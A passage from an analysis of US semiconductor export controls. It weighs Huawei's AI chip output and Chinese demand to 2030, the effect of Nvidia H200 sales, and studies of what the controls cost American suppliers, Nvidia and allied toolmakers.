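The evidence for 2026 fits the first case. SMIC's factories are running at almost full capacity, customers wait more than a year for the latest chips, and Huawei has raised its prices.

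Even so, H200 sales could hurt Huawei by lowering its prices. If competition cut the price of a 950DT card from 250,000 yuan to 200,000, Huawei would lose 16 billion yuan ($2.4 billion) in revenue on the 320,000 cards in Epoch AI's estimate, money that could have paid for research. State funding makes Huawei's suppliers less likely to cut back on building factories for fear of American competition.

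Demand might limit Huawei's AI chip sales by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year. Assuming Chinese companies would buy 2 million in 2026 if they could get them, demand would have to grow by about 57% a year to reach 12 million in 2030, or 73% a year to reach 18 million. If demand grew more slowly, Huawei's output would exceed it. Growth that slow is possible if the AI boom fades, but it would be a big change from recent years.

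By 2030, however, one million H200s would provide only 6–8% as much computing power as the chips Huawei made. To take many orders from Huawei, Nvidia would have to sell several million H200s or a smaller number of much newer chips. The policy would therefore be most likely to work when it required selling China the most computing power.

Beijing can also decide how many orders Huawei loses to American suppliers. Nvidia, for example, cannot sell to state-funded data centres at any price. If Chinese suppliers had unsold chips, Beijing would have even more reason to keep American chips out.

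### What the controls cost foreign suppliers

American companies lose sales because of the controls. Crosignani and colleagues studied 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers the United States restricted between 2010 and 2022. The suppliers' share prices fell an average of 2.5% relative to the market, a loss in market value of $857 million each and about $130 billion in total. Over the next three years, the suppliers had 8.6% less revenue and 6.6% fewer employees than similar companies. Many also dropped Chinese customers who were not restricted, perhaps for fear of accidentally breaking the rules, and did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries.

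The estimates for revenue and jobs may be somewhat high, because the main analysis leaves out 17 cases in which the first restriction on a customer was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Including those cases gives similar but less precise results. The suppliers did not significantly cut investment in buildings and equipment. This finding casts some doubt on the claim that lost sales to China leave American companies with too little money to invest in their future, though it does not cover research spending.

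Nvidia, by contrast, has grown quickly under the controls. Its annual revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130 billion two years later. Its sales to China roughly tripled over the same period, to $17 billion, though they fell as a share of its revenue. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 then led to a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. But Nvidia can barely meet even American demand, as McGuire points out, so other buyers take the chips it cannot sell in China.

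A supplier with a specialised product and few other customers can't easily replace lost Chinese sales, which may be why the average company in the New York Fed's study did so much worse than Nvidia. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that losing Chinese sales could eventually weaken American companies' research. A study discussed in CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no such effect from the recent controls so far.

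Forecasts of a complete break with China show much larger losses. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Chinese companies would pick up only $9 billion of those sales, while South Korean companies would gain $21 billion and European companies $15 billion, so most of the benefit would go to American allies, at least at first. The present controls are far narrower, and Long opposes extending them.

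Bonnet and colleagues found that allied toolmakers gained from the early controls, while American exports of chipmaking equipment did not fall significantly. The longer-term problem for allied toolmakers is that Chinese toolmakers gained 25 percentage points of the Chinese market in three years. That share is worth about $11 billion a year at the spending Goldman Sachs expects for 2026, though some of it would have gone to Chinese companies anyway.

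Foreign toolmakers may find it harder than Nvidia to win back lost Chinese sales. A company that runs its models on both Nvidia and Huawei chips can buy whichever is better next year, but a factory that has spent months tuning its process around a Chinese etching machine would have to test and adjust that process again before switching back.
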